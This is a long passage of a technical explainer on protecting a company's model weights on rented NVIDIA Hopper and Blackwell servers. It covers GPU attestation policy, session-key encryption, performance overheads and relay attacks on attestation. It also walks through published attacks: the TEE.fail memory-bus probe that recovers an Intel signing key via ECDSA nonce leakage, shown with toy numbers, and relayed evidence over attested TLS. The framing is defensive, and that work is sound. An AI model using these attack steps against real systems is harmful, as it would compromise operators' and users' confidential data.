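Manifests can also go out of date while the firmware stays the same. In Intel's sample, the certificates for the two GPU manifests expire in October and December 2027. Unless NVIDIA renews them, a strict verifier will then start rejecting the unchanged server.

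### How a memory repair made genuine GPUs fail

The fuse repair mentioned earlier, which disables a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs, has caused legitimate GPUs to fail attestation. NVIDIA's diagnostics make the repair to reduce the number of GPUs customers return as defective. According to NVIDIA's advisory, drivers before r550.127.05 didn't recognise the resulting measurements as legitimate, so attestation failed with a mismatch.

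The table shows how this might look with made-up two-digit hashes. It assumes NVIDIA fixed the problem by adding the repaired value to the newer driver's manifest, which would be the simplest way.

| Record for the memory configuration | With driver 550.90.12 | With driver 550.127.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | 40 | 40 or 4b |
| Unrepaired GPU reports 40 | Pass | Pass |
| Repaired GPU reports 4b | Fail | Pass |
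| GPU with unknown change reports 77 | Fail | Fail |

With the older driver, the company can't distinguish the repaired GPU from the one with the unknown change, because both fail. NVIDIA suggests that customers show its advisory to their security teams to confirm that a failure has this harmless cause, but a dishonest operator could use the same advisory to explain away an unknown change.

The company can run a better test because it chooses the driver in its own CVM. It can withhold the model key, upgrade the driver and attest again. The upgrade changes the company's disk image, so the company must first approve a new launch measurement. If the GPU now passes, the repair probably caused the earlier failure. If it still fails, the company should ask for a different server.

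The advisory's title gives the affected range as r550.0 to r550.90.12, but its list of affected versions also includes 550.113. Someone who checked only the title might upgrade to 550.113 and still have the problem.

### Local and remote verification

The company can choose where to compare the report with the manifests.

| Verifier | Where the comparison runs | What still comes from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
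| NVIDIA's local verifier | In the company's CVM | Manifests and revocation status |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | In NVIDIA's cloud | Everything, including the verdict |
| Intel Trust Authority, default | In NVIDIA's cloud | Everything on the GPU side |
| Intel Trust Authority, local option | In a locally deployed component | Manifests and revocation status |

NVIDIA's current attestation software, an open-source C++ program that succeeds the Python tools, runs the local verifier with one command. Only the comparison is local. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists NVIDIA's manifest and status services as part of the process.

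A verifier running in the CVM is only as reliable as the CVM. If the operator started an altered image, a fake verifier in that image could report success without contacting any GPU. The company's key service can therefore rely on a local result only after it has used the CPU's attestation evidence to check the CVM.

With the remote service, the CVM sends the report, certificates and nonce to NVIDIA over an encrypted connection. The service performs the checks and returns a signed token, which the company verifies with public keys that NVIDIA publishes. In the 2023 design that Nertney describes, the service signs tokens with a temporary key whose certificate lasts 24 hours, so a stolen signing key would soon be useless.

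The service also stores each nonce for 24 hours, along with a hash from the GPU's certificate, and rejects repeats. However, each server instance keeps its own record, so a replay that reaches a different instance might get through. The company therefore still needs to check that the nonce in the token matches the one it sent.

Intel Trust Authority is a separate service that accepts evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request, enough for the rented server. Intel checks the evidence from its own TDX, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA, verifies the token NVIDIA returns and includes it in its own token. This saves the company some work, but Intel doesn't independently check the GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns an error and no token. Intel recommends that customers retry, and that production users supply an NVIDIA service key, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability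 without one.

### The token and an acceptance policy

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of the token, which in version 3.0 are an overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. The signed part contains a hash of each set, so nobody can swap one GPU's claims for another's without being noticed. Most claims record whether a particular check succeeded, such as whether the verifier could fetch the VBIOS manifest. Others give the GPU's model, its identifier, and its driver and VBIOS versions.

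The company shouldn't release its model key just because the overall result is "true". Suppose the rented server has eight B200s, and the company has tested its model with the versions in Intel's sample, driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. A sensible policy for its key service would be:

- The token has a valid signature from the expected service, hasn't expired and contains the nonce the key service just sent.
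- It covers exactly eight GPUs with eight different identifiers, all of the expected model.
- The overall result is "true", and each GPU's measurements match.
- Secure boot is on and debugging is off for every GPU.
- Every certificate is valid, its revocation status is "good", the status answer is fresh, and there are no warnings.
- The driver is the tested version, and the VBIOS is that version or a later approved one.
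- If any claim is missing or any service fails to answer, the key service refuses.

The count is needed because the overall result covers only the GPUs in the request. If the request left out one of the eight GPUs, the result could still be "true", and the company might load an eighth of its weights onto an unchecked GPU. Requiring different identifiers prevents one genuine GPU from being counted as several.

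Nertney writes that NVIDIA's service applies its own policy after the comparison, so that it can accept a GPU with a known mismatch. The company may not want to accept the same exceptions as NVIDIA, which is a reason to check each GPU's measurements separately.

The rule on warnings covers certificates on hold, a kind of revocation that the issuer can later reverse. When a certificate is on hold, NVIDIA's token includes a warning. The company doesn't know why NVIDIA suspended the GPU, and it can rent another, so it loses little by refusing this one.

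For Hopper, a starting point for the minimum version is NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, which require VBIOS 96.00.D9.00 or later for confidential mode with one H100 or H200 per virtual machine. An H100 that reports 96.00.9F.00.01 is below this minimum, since the third field appears to be hexadecimal, where 9F is 159 and D9 is 217. That GPU should fail the company's policy even if all its measurements match the manifest for its version.

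The required VBIOS is part of Hopper firmware 1.8.0, which is later than the 1.6.0 release that fixed the board's management controller. But the GPU's report doesn't appear to include measurements of that controller, so the VBIOS version is only indirect evidence that the operator has installed the fix.

The "architecture check" claim is best left out of the policy. According to NVIDIA's reference, it indicates that the GPU is either Ampere or Hopper, but in Intel's sample it is "true" for Blackwell GPUs. The reference is probably out of date. The model name is a safer way to tell which GPU the company has.

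A verifier must also check the switches in an eight-GPU Hopper server, because traffic between the GPUs passes through them unencrypted. NVIDIA publishes manifests for the switch firmware, and an optional claim in each GPU's attestation token appears to identify the switches that GPU connects to. The verifier can compare those switches with the ones that passed their own attestation.

When a GPU fails attestation, the remote service's older tokens can be more helpful than the new ones. A version 1.0 token can list the records that didn't match, with their reported and expected values. A version 3.0 token gives only "success" or "fail" for the whole comparison, so it wouldn't help the company narrow down a case like the memory repair.

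### Who enforces the result

Published accounts disagree on what happens after a GPU passes or fails attestation. Gu and colleagues write that after a pass, the user can choose to move the GPU into a "ready" state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys, which encrypt its traffic with the CVM, only after the attestation chain validates. If so, the hardware itself would enforce the result. NVIDIA's introduction to its attestation tools adds to the confusion by calling attestation a "gatekeeper" that comes before confidential computing modes.

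NVIDIA's technical documentation supports Gu and colleagues. The guide to the current attestation software states that the GPU "is not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The user, or the system that manages the server, has to do this with a separate command:

sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1

Until then, the GPU doesn't accept work. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* describes the ready state as a setting that controls whether client requests are accepted.

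The order of events also counts against the other account. The driver and the GPU agree on their session keys while the driver is loading, and the verifier needs that driver to request the report, so the keys exist before any attestation result does. Nertney's 30-step description also includes no step that sends the verdict back to the GPU. In the last step, the relying party decides whether to allow or block the device. Asad and Grunseid's paper is about performance. They didn't measure attestation and state that they audited no security property, so their one sentence on the subject is weak evidence.

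NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) is harder to reconcile with the other documents. It says the driver sets the ready state to track whether the infrastructure has passed attestation. The driver most likely stores this setting when someone runs the command. The guide also warns against changing the state back to "not ready" after attestation, because the driver then fails to load and the customer has to reset the virtual machine.

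The command that sets a GPU to ready doesn't require a successful attestation, so a GPU in the ready state may not have passed one. Google Cloud's instructions, for example, have customers confirm that confidential mode is on and then set the GPU to ready after each reboot, with no attestation between the two steps.

The company has to enforce the attestation result itself, and it can do so in two places. The first is inside the CVM, where a start-up script can protect an uncompromised CVM from a bad GPU by running the attestation and setting the GPU to ready only if it passes. The script has to stop on a failure, and the company has to include it in the measured disk image so that the operator can't replace it.

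The other place is the key service, which the operator can't control. An NVIDIA blog post describes this arrangement, in which the CVM receives secrets such as model decryption keys only after verification. A malicious CVM that skips attestation and marks its eight GPUs as ready can use them, but it doesn't receive the keys to decrypt the model.

According to the same post, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up and adds no delay to individual requests. A server may run for months on a single check, and if NVIDIA revokes one of its GPUs in the second month, the company won't notice. To detect this, the company could repeat the attestation every day with a new nonce. But the server would already have the model key, so the company could only stop sending it customer data and new secrets.

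### Depending on NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity key, and writes and signs the firmware. According to its *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA also provides the services that publish the reference values, report revocations and deliver a verdict. A mistake or break-in at NVIDIA could therefore undermine several of the checks at once. For example, someone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys for both firmware and manifests could make malicious firmware pass the checks on every server, and the company would see nothing unusual.

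Outsiders also have no obvious way to work out the reference values themselves. The forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply explained what the measurements cover but gave no method. With open firmware such as Caliptra's, a customer could compile the code and compare hashes.

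Some of this dependence is unavoidable. If NVIDIA itself were dishonest, a different verifier wouldn't help much, because NVIDIA could have built the GPU to sign false reports. The more realistic risks are that somebody breaks into NVIDIA's remote service, that a government orders NVIDIA to change a result, or that the service is down when the company needs to restart its servers. The service has to sign tokens at all hours, so its keys are more exposed than a root key that NVIDIA can keep offline. An attacker who took over the service could approve any machine without touching its firmware.

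Local verification removes this risk, and the company can add protection by saving the manifests. It needs only two for each combination of driver and VBIOS, and Nertney writes that NVIDIA doesn't change a manifest after publishing it. The company could check both once and copy their values into its own policy. If someone later published a false manifest under the same name, the company's verifier would still use the saved values.

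Revocation status is harder to save. A response from Monday can't reflect a revocation from Tuesday or include a nonce the verifier chose on Tuesday. If the company accepts responses up to seven days old, a thief can use a stolen GPU key for up to a week after NVIDIA revokes its certificate. Nertney acknowledges that verification on a network with no outside connection may rely on stale data.

NVIDIA offers a product for such networks called Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. On a rented server, the "customer" might be the operator. The operator couldn't forge the stored data, because NVIDIA signs it, but could keep serving an old revocation answer. The company would therefore do better to run the store next to its own key service.

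## Session keys and encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU

A GPU that passes attestation must still receive the model over hardware that the operator controls. The company's confidential virtual machine (CVM) and its eight GPUs communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analysers, which sit between a device and the host and quietly record the traffic, are common in the industry. A dishonest hypervisor could read the data without an analyser, because the data passes through memory that the hypervisor can access. The CVM's driver and each GPU therefore encrypt the traffic between them with temporary session keys.

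### Agreeing on a secret over the operator's bus

While the driver is loading, it opens an SPDM session with the GPU system processor (GSP). The two sides need a shared secret, but the operator can record everything they send. They use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which works like this with the toy public numbers 2 and 101:

1. The driver picks the secret 9 and sends 2⁹ mod 101 = 7.
2. The GPU picks the secret 14 and sends 2¹⁴ mod 101 = 22.
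3. The driver computes 22⁹ mod 101 = 20.
4. The GPU computes 7¹⁴ mod 101 = 20.

Both sides now have 20, which never crossed the bus. The operator saw only 7 and 22. With numbers this small, the operator could find the secrets by trial and error, but that isn't feasible with the much larger numbers used in practice. The operator could still pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, so the driver also has to authenticate the GPU, which it can do through SPDM.

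The driver and GPU derive all their working keys from this master secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Work from ordinary programs (2), work from the kernel (2), commands to erase memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, with 4 keys for each of 8 engines | 32 |

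The copy engines move data in and out of GPU memory, so the weights and prompts are most likely encrypted with the engines' keys. Each engine has one key for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back, with separate pairs for ordinary programs and the kernel. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it has no keys for data coming back. Its keys come in pairs, one for data encryption and one for signing commands.

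NVIDIA probably separates the keys this way for standard reasons, though Gu and colleagues don't explain the choice. If a flaw exposes one engine's key, the other engines' traffic stays protected. Because keys are also separated by privilege, an attacker who takes over an ordinary program in the CVM gets the user keys but can't use them to forge the kernel's commands, such as those that change the GPU's memory mappings. Separate keys for each direction prevent a problem with message counters.

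### Counting messages to stop replays

The CPU and GPU encrypt their traffic using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Each message has its own 96-bit initialization vector (IV), so identical messages look different once encrypted. AES-GCM also produces an authentication tag for each message, and the receiver rejects the message if the tag doesn't match.

The CVM and GPU must never encrypt two messages with the same key and IV, because an attacker could then learn something about both messages. If they shared one key and both started their IV counters at 1, their first messages would have the same key and IV. Using a separate key for each direction prevents this.

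The IV goes up with every message, and the CPU and GPU each keep their own count. Suppose the operator records message 41 on its way to the GPU. The GPU decrypts it and moves on to 42. If the operator sends the recording again, the GPU tries to decrypt it with 42, the authentication tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails. The operator can't get around this by changing a number in the message, because the GPU uses only its own count.

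All channels on one copy engine share its keys, but Gu and colleagues found that each channel counts its messages separately. Two channels that both reached message 41 would use the same IV unless part of it identified the channel. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that an application in Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, crashes if it runs out of IVs. A full 96-bit counter would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second, so the part of the IV that counts messages must be much shorter, which would leave room for a channel identifier.

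Replacing the keys resets the count. As of those August 2025 notes, NVIDIA's software couldn't do this during a session in Protected PCIe or on Blackwell. In Protected PCIe, the company would have to shut down its CVM, start another, and repeat attestation to get the model key.

### The staging buffer

The CPU blocks devices from a CVM's private memory, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from there. The data goes through a staging buffer, usually called a bounce buffer, in shared memory that the operator can also read. To send a block of weights:

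1. Software in the CVM encrypts the block and puts the result in the buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU reads the buffer over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the block into protected GPU memory.

Results return the same way in reverse. The CVM does its encryption in software on the CPU, and Asad and Grunseid found that this is limited to about one CPU core's worth of work at a time for each GPU. Adding threads didn't help, and using 16 roughly halved the speed of transfers to the GPU. In their tests, large transfers ran at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, each GPU's eighth of the 1-terabyte model would take 12.5 seconds to load.

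The loading software can make a much bigger difference. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) loaded a 59-gibibyte model onto a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, in confidential mode. This took 287 seconds with the default loader in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It took 8.4 seconds when they spread the copying over eight CUDA contexts (separate working sessions on the GPU) that they had prepared in advance. At those rates, a 125-gigabyte share of the company's model would take about nine minutes with the default loader or 17 seconds with the eight contexts, provided the eight GPUs don't slow each other down.

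### Direct access with TDISP and IDE

The intended replacement for staging buffers lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. It combines two standards. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a CVM accepts a device into its trusted environment. Under Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the PCIe hardware encrypts and authenticates the traffic.

As Gu and colleagues describe it, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts a security manager inside the GPU over SPDM. The component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the hardware that controls devices' memory access lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory. In Intel's version, a bit in each PCIe packet marks the packet as trusted.

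This removes the extra copy and the software encryption. It should also help with models spread over several servers. In current confidential modes, a network card can't transfer data directly to or from GPU memory, so the data has to go through the CPU.

Direct access requires support from the CPU, GPU, firmware, drivers and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as a future feature. Linux gained initial support in version 6.19, in February 2026. According to release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still support only staging buffers. The feature was not yet available on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid described in June 2026, and NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* still refers to "bounce-buffer CC modes". For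 now, the company should assume that its rented server uses staging buffers.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

| Data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs, over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| In the GPU's on-package memory | Behind a firewall, apparently plaintext | Behind a firewall, apparently plaintext |

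Hopper protects traffic between GPUs by giving all eight GPUs and their four switches to one CVM. Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but software support for it came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with NVLink encryption on the 590 driver.

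On a B300 server, the operator can also divide the eight GPUs among several confidential tenants. The operator's software programs the switches, and Yin and Wang point out that tenants can't yet attest that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should at least keep misrouted traffic unreadable.

Sources disagree about whether the on-package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights while the model runs, is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects HBM instead, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also write that HBM isn't encrypted.

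NVIDIA's documents suggest that the H100 and B200 do not encrypt data in HBM. The 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package, but not for the H100 or B200. Asad and Grunseid's list of encrypted boundaries also omits GPU memory. If HBM is in plaintext, someone who opened and probed the GPU package could read the weights, but the usual threat model excludes such laboratory attacks.

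### What the operator can still see

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested what an H100 reveals to its host. They began with BAR0, a 16-megabyte range of addresses through which the host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. Their program read the whole range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
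|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The change comes from NVIDIA's BAR0 Decoupler firewall. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the GPU, but the public can't tell what most of the 1,042 fields contain. They may be harmless, like temperature readings. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to document each field and explain why it has to stay visible. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones an operator could change.

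They also found that the commands the driver sends to the GSP have encrypted contents, but that the headers and queue pointers are in plaintext in shared memory. An attacker on the host first has to find them in the CVM's large memory. This is easy because the driver keeps a table of queue addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. The attacker can check each 4,096-byte page for one that starts with its own address.

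From there, the attacker can follow the progress of commands and sometimes infer their type from their length. Changing the pointers might also make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands, though Gu and colleagues don't report doing this successfully. A repeated command should fail its check if these commands have the same kind of counter as the copy engines. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the contents.

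An observer could also use timing to distinguish large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and GSP over the life of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of it was spent sending the command, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. Gu and colleagues suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

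Some of SEC2's traffic is exposed too. The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them, and the signal that reports completion has no protection. An attacker could read the commands or tamper with the signal. Newer drivers have a separate key for encrypting these commands. Gu and colleagues found that the key was unused, and they think NVIDIA may intend to encrypt the commands later.

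None of this exposed the weights or prompts. However, those mostly travel through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requested but not everything it did with them, so they rated its security as unknown. They tested single H100s, and newer drivers may behave differently. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a response.

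### The cost on Blackwell

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication, so it depends heavily on the model and the software. The table gives results from mid-2026, including NVIDIA's own from *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. SGLang is another program for serving models.

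| Measured by | GPU | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, vLLM | 28% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Kimi K2.6, vLLM | 30–48% |

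NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, which is close to its best case. The average over the 14 settings in its table is about 96%.

Users also notice the delay. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on unpatched SGLang, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time between tokens rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. For Kimi K2.6, Verma and Drean found that the time between tokens more than doubled with a single short request but rose by 49% with 32 long ones.

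Much of the loss comes from serving software that expects copies to run in the background. After each step, the GPU sends the new token to the CPU. Normally the software prepares the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the thread that requested it, and the GPU sits idle. Patches for SGLang move the wait to another thread. With these and related patches, Asad and Grunseid measured almost no loss for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU. In vLLM, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput on one model by changing one setting so that the software no longer tries to overlap the work.

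Starting work on the GPU also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds for each command that launches a piece of GPU code. In one vLLM test with eight requests at a time, the software sent about 185 such commands per step:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

on top of a normal step of 4.5 milliseconds. The software can reduce this by recording a sequence of commands as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with one command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

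Yin and Wang, however, ruled out launch commands as the cause in their own vLLM test. They traced nearly all the lost time to 1,138 small copies, which took 1.4 milliseconds each instead of 0.03. Both findings could be right, because Yin and Wang ran 128 requests at once. Each step therefore took over 20 milliseconds, and the CPU may have had time to send the next commands while the GPU was still busy.

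With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduces bandwidth by 10–18% and makes small writes between GPUs about four times slower. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt. For MiniMax-M2.7, the total performance loss was 14% for 256-token answers but only 1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the typical loss to 1.5%, but the company can't fit its weights on four B200s. It can still choose patched software, and it should measure the loss with its own mix of prompts and answers.

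Training tends to lose more performance because the GPUs exchange so much data. Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of about 10–13% on eight B200s with 16-bit arithmetic. Verma and Drean measured 21–30% on eight B300s.

### Earlier results on Hopper

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports throughput losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. Verma and Drean found a similar pattern on a single H200, with a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

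In Yin and Wang's tests, transfers from the CPU slowed about as much on Hopper as on Blackwell, falling from 55 to 10 gigabytes per second on an H200 and from 55 to 11 on a B300. Blackwell finishes its calculations sooner, so similar delays take up a larger share of its total time.

Verma and Drean also blame the loss of multicast, which lets the switches combine data from several GPUs. They write that confidential mode disables it on Blackwell but not on Hopper, where the switches are inside the trusted boundary. However, NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too. Unless a later release restored them, multicast probably doesn't explain the difference.

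## Tying the evidence to one machine and one connection

Before the company's key service releases the model key, it checks a report from the CPU and reports from eight GPUs. It then sends the key over an encrypted connection. The reports and the connection can all be genuine and still involve three different machines. A dishonest operator could collect the CPU report from an untouched server and the GPU reports from another server, while the connection ends at a third machine with no protection. Every signature would be valid and every measurement would match, but the unprotected machine would get the model key.

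In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device and presents the device's answer as their own. A nonce alone doesn't prevent this, because the genuine device will sign a fresh nonce for whoever sends it.

### Combining the reports from one server

Sending the same nonce to every device doesn't show that the devices share a server, since an attacker can pass one nonce to many machines.

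A better design has the confidential virtual machine (CVM) vouch for everything else. AMD's and Intel's CPU reports both have a field that software in the CVM can fill with data of its choice, and the signature covers that field. On the rented server, combined attestation could work like this:

1. The key service sends a nonce.
2. The CVM generates a new key pair for the connection.
3. The CVM passes the nonce to its eight GPUs and, on Hopper, to the four switches between them. Each device signs a report.
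4. The CVM hashes the nonce, its public key and all twelve reports together, and puts the hash in the CPU report.
5. The key service checks all thirteen reports and recomputes the hash.

If somebody swaps in a GPU report from another server, the hash no longer matches. The CVM could still include a false report itself, but the CPU report contains a measurement of the CVM's code. If that code is the company's own, it requests reports only from the GPUs that its driver has opened encrypted sessions with.

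The company can leave the network cards out for now, because they handle only encrypted data. That will change if a later confidential mode lets the cards read GPU memory directly.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a shorter version for a service that runs AI features on users' private messages. The CVM checks its GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails. It accepts only the VBIOS and switch firmware versions that Meta has written into the checking code. A user's phone then verifies only the CPU report, which contains hashes of the connection's public key and of a bundle that includes the phone's nonce. This is much less work for the phone because it relies on the measured code to check the GPU.

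Both designs fail if somebody else can sign CPU reports.

### How TEE.fail produced a false CPU report

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed a way to steal an Intel server's signing key in *TEE.fail*. They used a probe that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

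The CPU encrypts this traffic deterministically. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, identical data at the same physical address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the probe records 5c, 91 and 5c at one address. The attacker can't decrypt 5c, but can tell that the first and third values are equal. If the attacker also knows that the first value was zero, they know that the third was zero too.

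This is enough to recover a signing key. In the usual elliptic-curve scheme, the signer picks a new secret number k for each signature. The software works through k in small pieces, and for each piece it reads an entry from a table in memory. By matching the encrypted entry to the encrypted table, the researchers learned k piece by piece. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

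s = (h + r × d) / k mod n.

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to get

d = (s × k − h) / r mod n.

In a toy version, n is 101, the private key is 23, k is 9, r is 14 and h is 40. Dividing by 9 means multiplying by 45, because 9 × 45 leaves a remainder of 1. The signer computes

s = (40 + 14 × 23) / 9 mod 101 = 59 × 45 mod 101 = 29.

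An attacker who has learned that k is 9 computes

d = (29 × 9 − 40) / 14 mod 101 = 19 × 65 mod 101 = 23,

which is the private key. One signature was enough in the real attack too.

The stolen key was the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, and Intel's software uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen key to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign reports with any contents, on any CPU, without a trusted execution environment (TEE) running.

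### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues then attacked dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software containers under Intel TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a language model front end, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

The researchers did this without breaking the GPU, which was genuine and signed a genuine report. The published descriptions of that report list nothing that would identify the CPU next to the GPU. Only the CPU's evidence linked the two, and that evidence was now false. In the five-step design above, the attacker would choose the hash in step 4 to match whatever GPU reports they had collected.

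AMD's processors are also vulnerable to the probe. The company's Zen 5 server chips hide a CVM's encrypted memory from the hypervisor to stop earlier, software-only attacks of this kind, but they don't hide it from a probe on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside an AMD CVM. The key belonged to software in the CVM, not to AMD's attestation system, so the result is less sweeping than the one on Intel. But a probe that can read a program's signing key might be able to read other secrets too.

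### Whether physical attacks count

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing CPUs.

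An older version of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, resisted this sort of attack because it varied the encryption on every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up that stronger encryption so that server versions could support up to 1 terabyte, about the size of the company's model.

Chuang and colleagues reply that the vendors' assumptions don't match how people use the technology. The vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere.

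Flashbots, which develops one of the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked, objected that they had used a non-production instance in a lab. It also pointed out that the attack needs physical access, and that its production system therefore restricts what operators may do. This is a fair defence of one product, but it relies on controls outside the TEE.

The server's operator owns the building, so the company renting the server is in the position that Chuang and colleagues describe. Even if the operator were honest, the company would have a problem if its key service accepted a valid report from any Intel CPU. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to answer the company's challenges. The attacker would also have to get the company to connect to the wrong machine, but that is easier than getting a probe into a guarded data centre.

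### Genuine evidence on the wrong connection

Some relay attacks need no physical access. The company and the CVM would normally communicate over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. TLS starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys with a Diffie-Hellman exchange and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence, often inside the server's certificate.

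*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warns that a compromised endpoint can present another system's properties as its own. It ties the evidence to the connection by putting information in the certificate.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found before the launch, eight of them severe. In one, the attestation report contained nothing chosen by the client, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys, set up a fake server anywhere and replayed the report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding to the report the random number that a TLS client sends at the start of each connection.

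That stops replays of old reports. It doesn't stop an attacker who forwards the number to a genuine CVM in real time.

### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was roughly this:

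if the client accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and the server issued that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x = y.

A relay can violate it, as in this example with the toy Diffie-Hellman numbers from earlier, 2 and 101. The company picks 9 and sends 7. The attacker answers with 22, so they share the secret 20. The attacker also opens a separate connection to the genuine CVM by sending 32. The CVM answers with 28, so they share the secret 69. The attacker passes the company's nonce to the CVM and returns the CVM's evidence to the company. If the evidence covers only the nonce, the company accepts it, even though x is 20 and y is 69. The attacker can then read everything the company sends.

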